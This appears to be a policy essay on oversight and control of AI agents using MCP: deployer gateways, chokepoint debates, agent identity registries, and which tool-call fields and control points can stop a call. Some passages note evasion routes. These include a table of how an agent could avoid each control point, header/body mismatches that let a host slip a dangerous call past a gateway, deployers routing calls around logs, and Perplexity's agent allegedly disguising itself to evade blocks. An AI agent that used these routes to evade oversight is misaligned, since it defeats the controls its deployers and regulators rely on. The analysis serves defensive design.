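ARMO, another security company, added that the practice is common. Jupyter, a program popular with data scientists, has started programs named in settings files since about 2015, and nobody has called that a critical vulnerability. ARMO also considers MCP safer than a widely used code editor feature, because MCP at least requires approval for each server. The comparison is fair to MCP's designers but not very reassuring, since OX worried mainly about products that let outsiders influence those settings.

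The proposed manifests would have broken existing local servers, and host developers would have had to enforce them. OX said its fix would protect users instantly, but because the SDK would have delivered the change to every project at once, any breakage would have spread just as quickly. An approved list of commands might have broken less, although someone would have had to decide what went on it.

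MCP's maintainers had already used an easier method for a related problem. *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation* (Delimarsky, 2025) requires hosts that let users install a local server with one click to show the full command they are about to run, warn that it may be dangerous and wait for the user's approval. The code editors Visual Studio Code and Cursor already did this. The rule changes no messages, so existing servers keep working. Delimarsky concedes that users may approve a malicious command anyway and that developers may build the safeguard badly.

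The maintainers could use the same method to strengthen oversight, by changing the recommendation to log tool use into a MUST without changing any servers. But servers could not detect whether a host complied, so somebody would still have to inspect the hosts.

Anthropic was probably right that the host's developer has the information needed to protect the settings, but OX was right that many developers would not use that information, at least not soon.

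### Controls that deployers add

Large deployers have begun to build the checks that MCP leaves out. Microsoft notes that MCP has no built-in step for checking whether an agent may use a particular tool with particular inputs at a particular time. Its Agent Governance Toolkit, an open-source project that was in public preview in April 2026, adds this step between the host's client and the tool servers.

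The toolkit scans tool descriptions for hidden instructions before they reach the model. When the model requests a call, ordinary software compares the request with the deployer's written rules and allows it, refuses it or holds it for approval. The toolkit then checks the server's reply before passing it on. A deployer can also shut down an agent that breaks the rules. In Microsoft's own tests, applying the rules added less than a millisecond to a call. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway*, the specification for this part of the toolkit, requires the system to refuse a call if one of its parts fails.

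Microsoft considers instructions to the model an inadequate substitute. It tried 60 prompts, 45 of them adversarial, on a system that relied only on written safety instructions, and recorded a policy violation rate of 26.67%. The test was small and internal, and Microsoft used it to argue for its toolkit, but it still reasonably illustrates why a company would want a fixed rule between an agent and its payroll system.

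The toolkit examines calls one at a time, so it can miss a harmful plan made up of permitted steps. But its rules do not depend on MCP and can also apply to ordinary web interfaces, messages between agents and custom protocols. This helps the case for neutrality, because a company that forbids its agents to delete customer records wants the rule to hold however the agents try to do it.

Snap's *MCP Gateway* describes a system in daily use at the company behind Snapchat. In an early test, an agent submitted a code change for an engineer, but the record listed the agent's application as the author. The engineer's identity was lost because each internal service could recognise only its direct caller. If service A called B and B called C, C had no information about A.

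Snap's solution is a token that names both the agent and whoever made the original request. Only a few trusted services can obtain a token on someone else's behalf, and they have to verify the person first. If an employee sends a request in Slack, for example, Snap checks Slack's signature on the message and looks up the sender.

When an agent working for a person tries to use a restricted tool, the gateway requires that both the agent and the person have access. An agent with access to one team's tool cannot use it for an employee outside that team. The agent also doesn't gain all of the employee's access, since it can use only the tools Snap has granted it. Registered agents start with read-only permissions. To get a tool that can destroy data, an agent needs approval from its own team and from the tool's owner.

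The gateway covers more than 60 tool servers and over 1,100 tools. In the week ending 11 October 2026, employees and Snap's internal agent, Casper, made about 1.6 million calls through it. Automated programs with their own accounts made several million more. Those programs do not act for a particular employee, so the double check does not cover most of the gateway's traffic, though the gateway still records it.

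A gateway can also show a company what its staff have already connected. MoonPay, a payments company with more than 30 million customers, had approved AI assistants and tried to supervise them through the web browser. Employees then linked the assistants directly to email, calendars and other internal systems through MCP. The security team had no reliable list of these connections and no record of what the assistants did through them.

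According to Agentic AI Foundation's *AI Governance in Regulated Industry*, MoonPay routes its agents' tool calls through a gateway from the software company Speakeasy. The gateway now covers more than 200 tool servers and has handled over 60,000 agent sessions. It logs the user, the prompt, the tool call and the result, and blocks unapproved servers by default. When MCP deprecated dynamic client registration, Speakeasy moved the system to the new method without any planning by MoonPay. A gateway can thus spare its customers some of the work of adapting to changes in the protocol.

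Speakeasy wrote this account together with MoonPay, and it reads like promotional material. The numbers measure how widely the companies installed the system, not how many dangerous calls it stopped or missed. A gateway also has no record of agents that never connect to it, including those that use unregistered tools.

MCP may eventually offer a standard place for such controls. The project has a working group on interceptors, which are programs that inspect or change messages in transit. According to Model Context Protocol, the project's security group regards interceptors as the main place to enforce security decisions while an agent is running. A standard place would save deployers some engineering, but they would still choose what the interceptors do.

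### When the deployer is the one under scrutiny

The end-to-end argument assumes that the people at the ends want the function to work. Someone who copies a file wants an accurate copy and so has good reason to check it, but a deployer whose agent has been misleading customers may have good reason to prevent a check. An overseer can use the argument to identify who has the necessary information, but also has to ask whether that party will use it honestly.

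Saltzer, Reed and Clark recognised a similar exception in discussing encryption. An application that needs to keep its data secret should encrypt the data itself. But the operator of a computer system may also want to encrypt everything that leaves it, in case a program inside tries to send out secrets, and cannot rely on that program to do the encrypting.

Microsoft's toolkit, Snap's gateway and MoonPay's system all put the deployer in the operator's position, as AgentBound does. Snap decides which tools Casper may use, and MoonPay's records go to its own security team. A regulator could use the logs only if the company shared them voluntarily or the law required it to keep them and hand them over.

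With such a requirement, deployers' records could be better evidence than anything in the protocol. MoonPay's logs connect an employee's request to the agent's action and its result, which a single tool server's records cannot do. An investigator would need that information to determine whether an employee ordered a suspicious transfer or the agent made a mistake.

However, the records would be hard to compare. Snap's token has meaning only inside Snap, and Microsoft gives agents trust scores from 0 to 1,000 that other companies' systems don't have to use. An auditor responsible for a hundred deployers might have to learn a hundred formats. A shared format for exported records, modelled on the message fields of Dave and colleagues, could solve this without changing MCP.

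Reports in a common format could still be incomplete. Microsoft's toolkit links each log entry mathematically to the one before it, so altering an old entry leaves a visible break. This helps catch an employee who tampers with one line. But a deployer that controls the whole system could route embarrassing calls around the toolkit, or rebuild the log from the beginning if no outsider holds an earlier copy.

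The position is stronger where the deployer controls only one end. A bank that offers payments through its own tool server does not have to trust the customer's host. It can verify the account, refuse a payment above a limit and keep its own record, and the customer's agent cannot switch any of this off. MCP already requires servers to control access, and a regulator can hold the bank responsible under rules unrelated to MCP. The bank may still be lax, but it would be putting its licence at risk.

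This helps less with local tools. When an agent edits files or runs a program on its deployer's machine, the deployer runs both the host and the tool server, so no bank or other independent company can record or refuse the call.

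## The case against giving anyone a chokepoint

People who oppose any chokepoint for agents expect someone to misuse it eventually. A system that can recognise and stop a fraudster's agent can also stop a journalist's, and the people who control it later may not share its founders' aims. Opponents worry that a state could use a hub against people in other countries, that a dominant firm could decide whose agents may act, and that records of tool calls could expose the people agents work for.

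### States and hubs

The argument about states draws on Farrell and Newman, who analyse coercion through hubs but do not campaign against it. An identity registry for agents could become a tool of coercion, as SWIFT did. If businesses around the world required the registry's credentials, its home government could demand its records on foreigners or order it to stop serving them, much as governments have pressured payment networks.

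MCP itself is not a hub, so the argument against chokepoints applies mainly to hubs that overseers might add, such as a central register or a compulsory gateway, and much less to an extra field in each message.

### Shops and shopping agents

The danger from dominant firms is easier to document, because large platforms already restrict agents. The best-known dispute is over Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity whose assistant can search Amazon and buy things at a user's request. Amazon (2025) wrote to Perplexity on 31 October that such agents must operate transparently and respect Amazon's decisions about agents in its store. Within days, Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an American anti-hacking law from 1986.

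In a public statement, Amazon compared Comet to food delivery apps and online travel agencies, which it said respect the wishes of the restaurants and airlines they deal with. It also complained that Comet gave customers a worse shopping experience. *On the Institutional Origins of the Agentic Web*, Chaffer's commentary in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology's Digest, summarises Amazon's further allegations that Comet posed as an ordinary Chrome browser, evaded its blocks on automated visitors and exposed customers' data to attackers. Amazon also said it had to pay to filter out advertising views that did not come from humans. Chaffer takes the security concerns seriously, partly because the internet company Cloudflare had separately documented Perplexity's use of "stealth" techniques.

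Perplexity replied that Amazon was "more interested in serving you ads, sponsored results", as Digital Commerce 360 (2025) reported. Both companies may be right, since disguised agents are a problem for a shop and its income is threatened when agents ignore advertisements.

In *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), the digital-rights group EFF and four allies, including the browser maker Mozilla, warned the appeals court against giving companies like Amazon "veto power" over how people use public information on their websites. They noted that Amazon's own shopping agent, Rufus, covers only products sold on Amazon, while an outside agent can compare prices across shops. By blocking outside agents, Amazon could remove itself, the world's largest seller, from their results. The EFF cites an estimate that airlines' efforts to undermine fare-comparison services cost American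 consumers $7.3 billion a year. The estimate predates shopping agents, but it gives some idea of what a company can gain by keeping comparison tools out.

Courts have so far disagreed about who is acting when an agent shops. According to a law firm's summary, Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), a district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction in March 2026, reasoning that Perplexity needed Amazon's permission even if the customer had given theirs. The Ninth Circuit appeals court reversed that decision on 4 August. The judges treated the assistant as a tool, so the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers (McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026). In September the court rejected another attempt by Amazon to overturn that ruling (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects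 Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

Perplexity's victory is narrow. The judges limited their decision to "access" under anti-hacking law and added that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. In comments published with McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon might now pursue the users instead, so the ruling could leave Perplexity's customers more exposed even though it protects the company.

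Some platforms already use their terms of service to restrict agents that make purchases. Rinehart (2026), in *The Coming Fight to Define the Agentic Web*, reports that eBay's user agreement now bans "buy-for-me agents". Shopify, which runs online shops for merchants, allows them if a person reviews the purchase. Most retailers have not followed eBay, and several large ones helped Google design a protocol for purchases by agents.

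Rinehart also gives the best general reason for restrictions. A human shopper is slow, but an agent can run many copies of itself at once, and online shops did not design their systems for customers like that. Human travel agents also owe legal duties to their clients. Rinehart considers it premature to force platforms to accept agents before anyone has dealt with these risks.

The economists Andrey Fradkin and Alex Imas, whose proposal Rinehart discusses, would give users a right to employ an agent that works through the user's own browser and login, acts only at the user's direction, identifies itself as an agent, and collects no more data than the transaction needs. Agents that identify themselves honestly are easier to supervise but also easier to exclude. If MCP required every agent to identify itself and no law limited a platform's reasons for refusing agents, the rule would strengthen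 the platforms and reward agents that lied.

Exclusion can also harm oversight. In *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), the ACLU and the Knight First Amendment Institute point out that journalists and researchers use automated tools to investigate platforms. In 2016, for instance, ProPublica reporters showed that Facebook let advertisers exclude particular ethnic groups, and after nearly three years of scrutiny the US housing department sued the company. The ACLU's immediate concern was criminal liability for such tools, but a platform that admitted only the agents it approved could also keep out its critics.

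### WhatsApp and rival chatbots

A European case shows how a company can close an interface that others have come to use. Businesses connect their systems to WhatsApp through an interface that its owner, Meta, provides. AI companies had used it to offer chatbots inside WhatsApp, free of charge. On 15 October 2025 Meta banned general-purpose assistants from the interface, which left its own Meta AI as the only one on WhatsApp. Meta readmitted competitors for a fee in March 2026.

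*Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (European Commission, 2026) reports the Commission's provisional findings that Meta was abusing a dominant position and that the fee amounted in practice to another ban. On 9 June 2026, the Commission gave Meta five working days to restore the old terms or face fines of up to 10% of annual turnover. The order lasts until the investigation ends or until June 2029, whichever comes first.

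*EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*, an Associated Press report by Kelvin Chan (2026), quotes Meta's objection that OpenAI and other very large companies would get a paid product for free, at the expense of the European businesses that pay for it. Meta said it would appeal. It had also argued that its competitors did not need access to WhatsApp and that technical pressures justified keeping them out. The Commission rejected both arguments in its full decision, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*.

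The case concerns chatbots that people write to, and the Commission has not reached a final decision. Still, it is a reason not to count on today's tool servers staying open. A company may welcome outside agents while it wants more traffic, then shut them out once it has its own agent.

Amazon and Meta restricted their competitors without an oversight system, because each already owned a service those competitors wanted to reach. Keeping oversight out of MCP would therefore not prevent such exclusions. A public authority with power over Meta had to step in before competitors regained access to WhatsApp, and by then they had spent almost eight months banned or facing the fee.

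### Who decides which agents count as verified

One way to deal with disguised agents is for a company that screens traffic for thousands of websites to keep a list of verified agents, so that the websites could turn the rest away. This would spare each site the work of checking, but an agent missing from the list might lose access to much of the web at once, even if its user had authorised what it was doing.

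Chaffer objects to this kind of dependence because, if an agent's identity and reputation exist only in a central registry, "a handful of gatekeeping institutions" decide whether it can operate. Chaffer calls control of the interfaces that agents need "bottleneck power" and warns that it could leave some people with agents that can do far less than others', even when all the agents have valid identification and permission. This resembles the concern about a few companies' influence within the AAIF, except that a verifier could exclude individual agents directly.

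Chaffer accepts that agents must identify themselves and proposes that they carry portable credentials, which are signed digital documents that any service can check. The credentials would establish who the agent is, who authorised it, what it may do and whether its user can withdraw the permission. A platform would still control where agents may go, but it would no longer control whether an agent could prove whom it represents.

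With a portable credential, a user who left one AI company could take their agent's proof of identity along, and a new service could check it without joining anyone's private scheme. However, someone has to issue the credential, and each service has to decide which issuers to trust. If most services trusted only two or three, those issuers would become the gatekeepers. Portable credentials therefore spread power only where several issuers compete and services accept all of them on equal terms.

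### When nobody answers for the agent

Even perfect identification may not make anyone responsible. In *The Internet Was Built For Human Agency*, Komaitis and Chowdhury (2026) warn that if the chain of agents, platforms and tools handling a task becomes opaque, "attribution may survive technically while accountability disappears in practice". They want a service to be able to find out who authorised an agent, for what, for how long and under what conditions, and they want people to be able to withdraw that permission.

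Suppose a traveller asks an assistant for a cheap hotel, and the assistant passes the job to another company's booking agent, which reserves a non-refundable room. The hotel's log correctly records which agent made the reservation, but the traveller still has nobody to claim the money from. The traveller never dealt with that agent, the assistant's maker blames the booking company, and the booking company followed the instructions it received.

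Komaitis and Chowdhury observe that MCP, A2A and several proposals for agent identity are becoming an "authority layer" for the internet without a shared model of accountability. Their short opinion essay does not measure how often responsibility gets lost. Engineers are working on a related problem. In *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, Bucci, Caballero and Karp argue that delegation fails when the agent acts rather than when someone grants the permission. For instance, the permission may be too broad, or the service that receives it may misinterpret it.

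This weakens the case for a chokepoint that only checks names. The hotel would also need to know what the traveller had permitted, and every agent in the chain would have to pass that on. Komaitis and Chowdhury want each action to be clearly traceable to the person or organisation that authorised it, but that would also let others learn a great deal about that person.

### What an agent's identity reveals

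Flanagan (2026) starts *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* by asking why anyone needs to know an agent's identity. A court may want to know who should pay for a mistake. A website may want to offer agents a faster service or keep attackers out. A shop may want to protect its business from customers who never see an advertisement. These purposes call for different information, and some don't require an identity. A shop can check that an agent has permission to spend 100 euros without learning who gave that permission.

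People have long faced tracking on the web, but Flanagan thinks agents could make it more revealing. A browsing history might show that someone visited several airlines' websites. An instruction to an agent could show that the person wants a flight that suits a medical condition, stays under a certain price and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. No single company involved in the booking needs all of that information.

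Flanagan is most worried about identifiers that let different services match their records. An airline, a pharmacy and a recruitment site may each know little about a customer, but a shared agent number would let them, or a data broker, combine their records into a detailed profile. Chan and colleagues suggest that an ID would let an investigator connect the parts of a crime that has been split up, but it would also let others connect an innocent person's activities.

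Removing names from the records may not be enough to protect people. Investigators could already identify some people in anonymous data, but the work usually took expertise and many hours. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) warn that AI agents could make this easier by combining scattered details with public information. A log of tool calls contains many such details, including places, dates and unusual requests.

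### Pseudonyms held by a registry

The main reply to these privacy objections is to let an agent prove that someone is responsible for it without revealing who. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe a design from a workshop of 25 people from universities, AI companies, standards bodies and regulators. Each agent would register with a third party, which would link it to a "principal", the person or company legally responsible for it. The agent would then receive a pairwise pseudonymous identifier (PPID) to show to the services it deals with.

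In existing login systems, the "pairwise" in PPID means that each service gets a different identifier for the same user, so two shops cannot match their records by comparing identifiers. Hadfield and colleagues' comparison of the PPID to a license plate is slightly misleading, because every camera on a road records the same plate. Using different identifiers addresses Flanagan's main worry, so a version that gave each agent one permanent number would lose much of the benefit.

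The registry could also hold an agent profile, with facts such as the agent's AI model, its principal and the limits of its authority. Services would choose how much to check. A shop selling a cheap item might ignore identity or only confirm that the PPID exists, while a bank might ask for proof that the agent could make a large transfer. Hadfield and colleagues think companies could begin with existing standards and without new legislation.

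### One purchase, step by step

Suppose Ana is preparing for a job interview and doesn't want her current employer to know. She asks her agent to buy a salary report for 40 euros from a research company that sells through its own tool server. Hadfield and colleagues leave many details open, but in a simple version the purchase could work as follows.

Ana has proved her identity to the registry and registered her agent. The registry issues a PPID for use with this seller, and the agent presents it with the order. The seller confirms with the registry that the PPID is valid and accepts payment. If the order were for 4,000 euros, the seller could also ask the registry, with the agent's permission, whether Ana had authorised that much.

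| Party | What it learns | What it need not learn |
|---|---|---|
| Seller | The PPID, the report and the time of the order | Ana's name and what her agent buys elsewhere |
| Registry | Ana's name, all her agent's PPIDs, and when this seller checked one | Which report the agent bought |
| Payment company | Ana's name, the seller and the price | Ana's reason for buying the report |
| Company that runs the agent | Ana's instructions and every call the agent makes for her | Very little |

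The PPID hides Ana's identity from the seller only if nothing else in the transaction reveals it. A payment that displays her name would reveal it, and so would an airline ticket, which has to name the passenger. The company running her agent may also know about the interview, whatever identifier the agent uses. Running both the agent and its model on Ana's own computer would avoid this.

If the agent malfunctions and floods the seller's server with thousands of false orders, the seller cannot look up Ana's name. But it can take the PPID and its records to a court, which can order the registry to identify her. Hadfield and colleagues would allow such disclosure only through due process and after an agent has caused harm. They also suggest a data escrow, in which a neutral third party holds the most sensitive information, including the link between the PPID and the person.

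The payment company could have identified Ana too, so the registry adds fairly little for purchases. It would be more useful against an agent that pays for nothing, such as one that attacks a website or sends threats. But the person behind such an agent has a strong reason not to register it. The registry can then help only if services refuse unregistered agents, which would turn an optional check into a chokepoint.

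Sub-agents make the record harder to keep. If Ana's agent starts three copies of itself to compare sellers, the registry has to record that all three belong to her and which permissions each has inherited. Hadfield and colleagues want a system that can follow agents as they split, copy themselves and merge, even if some exist for only 20 milliseconds.

### If the registry fails

The registry protects Ana from the seller by collecting more information about her itself. In the simple version, it can match all her PPIDs, and each check reveals which service her agent is visiting. Hadfield and colleagues acknowledge the risk of exposing sensitive information, especially with centralised registries.

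A thief who copied the registry's files could match the PPIDs in any seller's old records to names. Ana could get new identifiers for future purchases, but her past ones would remain exposed. A thief who could also change the files might do worse by registering a criminal's agent in Ana's name.

Instead of breaking into the registry, a government could order it to name everyone whose agent had consulted a certain clinic or newspaper, or to cancel the identifiers of people it wanted to exclude. "Due process" would protect Ana only as well as the courts with power over the registry enforced it, and those courts might be in a country where she can't vote and has no lawyer.

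Better designs can reduce the damage. The registry could give Ana's agent a signed credential that sellers check themselves, so the registry would not learn of each visit. Sellers might then learn later that the registry had cancelled a credential, unless it expired quickly. Two institutions in different countries could each hold half of the information needed to identify her, so that neither could do it alone, but this would also slow legitimate investigations.

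None of these measures removes the power to exclude. In an emergency the registry could suspend an agent's PPIDs within seconds without revealing anyone's name, which would help a bank under attack. But that privacy would do little to help someone suspended by mistake or for political reasons. That person would need a quick appeal and another registry accepted by the services they rely on.

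## What a tool call reveals and where it can be stopped

All three positions depend on what a tool call contains. People who want oversight built into MCP need calls to include enough information for an overseer to act on. Supporters of a neutral protocol expect the host and the tool server to have more information than any message contains, while opponents of chokepoints fear that calls already reveal too much. The revision of 28 July 2026 considerably changed the format of a call.

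### One call, field by field

Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) gives the example of an agent that queries a database through a remote tool server. The tool, `execute_sql`, takes as arguments the region where the query should run and the query itself, which here selects every record in a table of users.

The host sends the call as a web request, with headers, which are short labelled lines, followed by a body containing the main content. TLS encrypts both, so a gateway can read them only if the encrypted connection ends at the gateway. The table follows the example and adds a trace number and an access token, which a real call may also carry.

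| Field | Value | Who can read it | Who could falsify it | What an overseer would learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method | `tools/call` | Gateway and server, from a header | The host, but the server should notice a mismatch with the body | The agent is using a tool, not just asking for a list of tools |
| Tool name | `execute_sql` | Gateway and server, from a header | The host, with the same risk | Which tool the agent wants |
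| Region | `us-west1` | Gateway and server, from a header, because the tool's developer chose to publish it | The host, with the same risk | Where the query will run |
| Query | Every record in the users table | The server, and a gateway that opens the body | The host or gateway can change it, but the server runs what it receives | What data the agent wants |
| Client name | ExampleClient 1.0.0 | The server, and a gateway that opens the body | The host, freely | What the application claims to be |
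| Trace number | A long code | The server, and a gateway that opens the body | The host, freely | Which other calls may belong to the same task |
| Access token | A code from the authorization server | Gateway and server, from a header | Hard to forge, but possible to steal or share | Which account is calling, if the overseer can look it up |

The method, tool name and arguments are fairly reliable because the server acts on them. If a host disguises a database query as a weather request, it gets weather data instead of the database records it wanted. The client name and trace number are less reliable because the host can falsify them and still get the result it wants.

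Even an accurate tool name may reveal little about what a call will do. `execute_sql` can read a table or delete it, so a gateway that checks only the name has to allow both or forbid both. But when an agent reads a file or another stored resource, the header contains the resource's full address, which might include a customer's name.

The body reveals more, but it may not contain everything either. In November 2026, Model Context Protocol (2026) presented a draft extension for transferring files. An agent that saves a large PDF to cloud storage would send the tool server only a description, including the file's type and size. The file would go straight to storage without passing through a gateway on the MCP connection. The description can include a digest, a kind of digital fingerprint, which would let an auditor check later whether a particular file was the one the agent sent.

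### Why the tool name is in the headers

Before July, the tool name and arguments appeared only in the body of the request. A company with database machines in Oregon and Belgium had to open and read the whole body to find out where to send a query. The Model Context Protocol proposal that introduced the new headers described them mainly as a way to avoid this work.

The change also helps with oversight, since most web security products can already filter requests by their headers. A gateway can block every call to a record-deleting tool without reading the request body. This is also better for privacy, because an overseer could enforce a ban on certain tools without reading what people's agents write.

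Tool developers can publish selected arguments in the same way, and hosts must then copy them into headers. A bank could publish the amount of each payment, so that a gateway could refuse anything over 10,000 euros without seeing who would receive the money. The rules allow text, whole numbers and true-or-false values but not decimals, so the bank might have to give the amount in cents. A regulator could require banks to publish payment amounts without any change to MCP. The proposal tells developers not to publish passwords or personal data.

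A dishonest host could name a harmless tool in the header and a dangerous one in the body. The gateway would let the request through, and the server would run the dangerous tool. To prevent this, any server that reads the body must compare it with the headers and reject the call if they differ. A gateway that reads only headers therefore relies on the server to catch mismatches, which gives an outsider little assurance if the deployer runs both.

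Older versions of MCP do not require this comparison, so Model Context Protocol advises gateways that enforce rules through the headers to reject calls that use an older version. But according to Model Context Protocol's *Supporting protocol revision 2026-07-28*, the official TypeScript SDK still uses the older protocol unless developers opt in to the new one. A gateway would therefore reject calls from many legitimate agents if it followed the advice, and would have to read the bodies of calls if it did not.

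Matching headers don't show that the agent has permission, either. A call's headers may match even when it names a customer account that the agent has no right to use. The proposal therefore requires a separate check against the permissions of whoever is logged in.

### Linking one call to the next

Under the previous version, the host and the server first opened a session, and the server could issue a session number that the host attached to every later call. The July revision removed sessions so that any machine in a large service could answer any call. Each call now carries its own protocol version and a list of the features the client supports, so an auditor can interpret the format of a recorded call from that call alone.

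A harmful plan may consist of several harmless-looking calls. An agent might look up a bank customer's address, change it and then order a replacement card. The number on each request won't show that the calls are linked, because a host may reuse a number once it has received the reply.

A handle can sometimes link tool calls. It is an identifier, such as a shopping basket number, that the server's own application creates and the model passes from one call to the next. Model Context Protocol (2026) recommends handles for work that takes several calls, partly because the model can see and reason about them. An invented handle would normally fail, so a shared handle is good evidence that calls are related. However, a basket number only links calls about that basket, and other services don't recognize it.

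Trace numbers can connect calls to different services. They follow Trace Context, a web standard that engineers use to find faults in systems made of many programs. The host gives a task a number, and each program passes it on, so an engineer can follow the task from the host to a tool server to a database. Some MCP software already did this before the July revision, which standardized the field names so that programs from different makers would use the same ones.

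An investigator could follow a task across several companies in the same way if they all kept the numbers and shared their records. But the fields are optional, and a host can start a new number for every call. An investigator often can't count on the help that engineers usually get when they look for a fault. If hosts did keep the same number throughout a task, companies could also combine their records about one person more easily, which is the danger Flanagan sees in shared identifiers.

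The old session number would not have helped much with such an investigation because it covered only one server. Removing it mainly took away an easy way for that server's operator to group calls.

### Who is calling

No field proves which model or deployer is behind a call. The client information gives the name and version of an application, such as a code editor, and a host can be set up to leave it out. The Model Context Protocol does not verify this information, and its documentation says servers should not rely on it for security decisions. No standard field identifies the model, so a host could switch from one company's model to another's without visibly changing the format of its calls.

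An access token is better evidence because the tool's operator can usually connect it to an account. But several agents may share an account, and the account may belong to an employee whose agent acts unsupervised. MCP's authorization rules assume that a person approves access in a browser, as Model Context Protocol acknowledges in its November 2026 roadmap. But more and more calls come from programs acting for someone who isn't present. Many existing servers instead use keys that users paste into their settings.

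The maintainers want servers to have a standard way to recognise an agent's own identity, and sub-agents to have narrower permissions than the agent that started them. They also plan to make callers prove they hold a secret key, so that a stolen token would not work without the key. The working group for these changes was still forming in November. Its plans would help an overseer find the account or program responsible for a request, but they do not include proof of which model wrote it.

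Consent is also hard to prove. Since July, a server can answer a call with a question such as "Delete 3 files?", and the host repeats the call with the answer attached. A server that records the question and answer has better evidence than a bare claim that the user agreed. But the host supplies the answer, and the server can't tell whether a person or a program gave it. The maintainers are discussing proof that a person is present.

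### The missing audit log

An overseer who checks calls afterwards needs records, but MCP has no common audit log. The standard fields of a request do not include the time or a signature, so whoever keeps the record has to add the time and could alter the contents later.

The logging feature that the July revision deprecated never filled this gap, and servers may now use it only for calls for which the host has requested logging. The Model Context Protocol list of changes recommends replacing it with OpenTelemetry, an open-source standard for recording what programs do. Local servers can write to the operating system's error output.

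Companies can therefore use monitoring tools they already have. OpenTelemetry has naming conventions for MCP, which could be a reasonable start for a common format. But each deployer still decides what to record, how long to keep it and who can see it.

Businesses have been asking for more auditing. According to awesome-ai-radar's *MCP 2026 Roadmap*, the plans published in March included audit trails as part of making MCP ready for large companies. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Enterprise Interest Group* (2026) also listed audit and compliance among the problems to discuss at the group's first monthly meeting in May. By August, most of the work for large companies had gone into authorization, according to Model Context Protocol's updated roadmap (2026). None of the five priorities in the November version mentions an audit log.

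### Where a call can be stopped

A call can fail at any of five places, and the deployer often controls more than one of them.

| Place | Who controls it | How it can stop a call | How an agent could avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry | The MCP project for the official one, companies for private ones | By not listing a tool server | The user enters the server's address directly |
| Authorization server | The tool's operator or a login service it trusts | By refusing an access token | The agent uses a server that needs no token |
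| Host | Its developer and the deployer | By not sending the call | The deployer chooses or builds another host |
| Gateway | Usually the deployer | By not forwarding the call | The host connects straight to the server |
| Tool server | The tool's operator, or the deployer if the server is local | By not carrying out the call | The agent finds another tool for the job |

A registry can limit which servers a host connects to before any tool call is made. Model Context Protocol's *Update on the Next MCP Protocol Release* describes the official registry as an open catalogue from which companies can make their own versions. A company might allow its hosts to connect only to servers in its private registry. Without such a restriction, a registry has less effect, because users can enter a server's address themselves, and removing a server from the catalogue does not disconnect hosts that already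 use it.

The authorization server grants or refuses access tokens, so a regulator could order a bank to refuse one to a particular customer's agent. But MCP's authorization rules apply only to remote servers. Local servers take their credentials from the machine they run on. Zhou and colleagues also found that many remote servers have no authentication.

The host is the first place where a program can examine the actual call. The host can compare the call with the user's instructions, which the gateway and the tool server normally don't have. Outsiders have the least control there, because the deployer chooses the host.

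The tool server's operator has the last chance to refuse a call and sees its actual arguments, whatever happened earlier. If that operator is independent of the deployer, as a bank is, the server is the most promising place for outside enforcement, although it receives only the calls addressed to it.

A host or gateway can sometimes stop a call that is under way. If the server is sending its reply in stages, closing the connection counts as cancelling the request, and the server should stop work as soon as it can, though a payment may have gone through by then.

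### Interceptors

Many companies have built their own programs to check tool calls in transit, but a check written for one gateway often won't work in another. SEP-1763, a proposal from November 2025, would add a standard form of these checks to the Model Context Protocol (MCP). MCP's *Interceptors Charter*, which sets out the responsible working group's plans, describes two types. A validator passes or fails a message, for example by failing any payment above a limit. A mutator changes the message, for example by removing a customer's name before a query leaves the company.

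When an outgoing message has to go through both mutators and validators, the mutators run first, so the validators check the version that will be sent. For incoming messages, the validators run first. MCP Hangar's *ADR-005* (2026), a planning note by the makers of a program that already filters MCP traffic, describes this order and two further settings.

In audit mode, a validator records its verdict but lets the message through, and a mutator records the change it would have made. A company could use this mode to try out a new rule before enforcing it. An outside auditor could use it to gain Farrell and Newman's power to observe without the power to block.

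The other setting determines what happens when an interceptor breaks down. If it "fails open", calls continue without the check. That may be sensible for a hospital's booking system, but a crashed audit logger would then leave a gap in the records.

Interceptors could run inside the host or server, in a separate program beside it, or as a remote service. The remote version is the most relevant to outside oversight. For example, a bank supervisor could run a validator and require banks to consult it before large transfers. The banks would have to set up their software to call the validator, and the supervisor would receive a copy of everything the validator checked, so this would be a chokepoint with all the dangers that opponents describe.

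SEP-1763 is not yet part of MCP. The working group, led by engineers from Bloomberg and Saxo Bank, received its charter on 21 April 2026. The original proposal was closed the next day in favour of a revised one, which on 1 May MCP Hangar described as still open and changing. A later copy of the Model Context Protocol charter still lists getting a proposal accepted as a goal. Interceptors are not among the priorities named in the November roadmap, and proposals outside those priorities face a longer wait and a stricter standard. The next version of MCP is due on 30 March 2027, and the maintainers will admit only proposals that are final by mid-January.

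Interceptors may not have to wait for that version, because slides by Bloomberg (2026) present them as an extension, and extensions have their own timetable. Extensions are also optional, so hosts and servers could ignore interceptors. Developers have published an experimental implementation in the programming language Go, and Bloomberg lists comparable products from Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI. The technology is evidently practical, but there is still no common standard that would let an overseer use the same check everywhere.

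### Rules on paper and in software

A rule in the specification helps an overseer only if the software follows it. In *AgentRFC*, Zheng and Zhang (2026) examined this for MCP, A2A and three other agent protocols. They extracted every rule in the specifications that affected security or behaviour and noted whether it was mandatory, recommended or optional. For MCP they found 37 such rules in eight documents.

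They then turned the rules into formal models, which a program could search for any sequence of steps that would violate one of eleven security principles. One principle requires the user's explicit consent for sensitive actions, and another requires at least as many audit records as messages. None of the protocols requires a complete audit trail, and MCP only recommends logging.

The search produced 33 violations across the five protocols. Many count as violations only because the principles are stricter than the protocols. A2A, for instance, has no rule about audit records, so a developer who keeps none has not broken the protocol. Zheng and Zhang label such cases separately from breaches of mandatory rules. The total is best read as a count of safeguards that are missing or weak by their standard.

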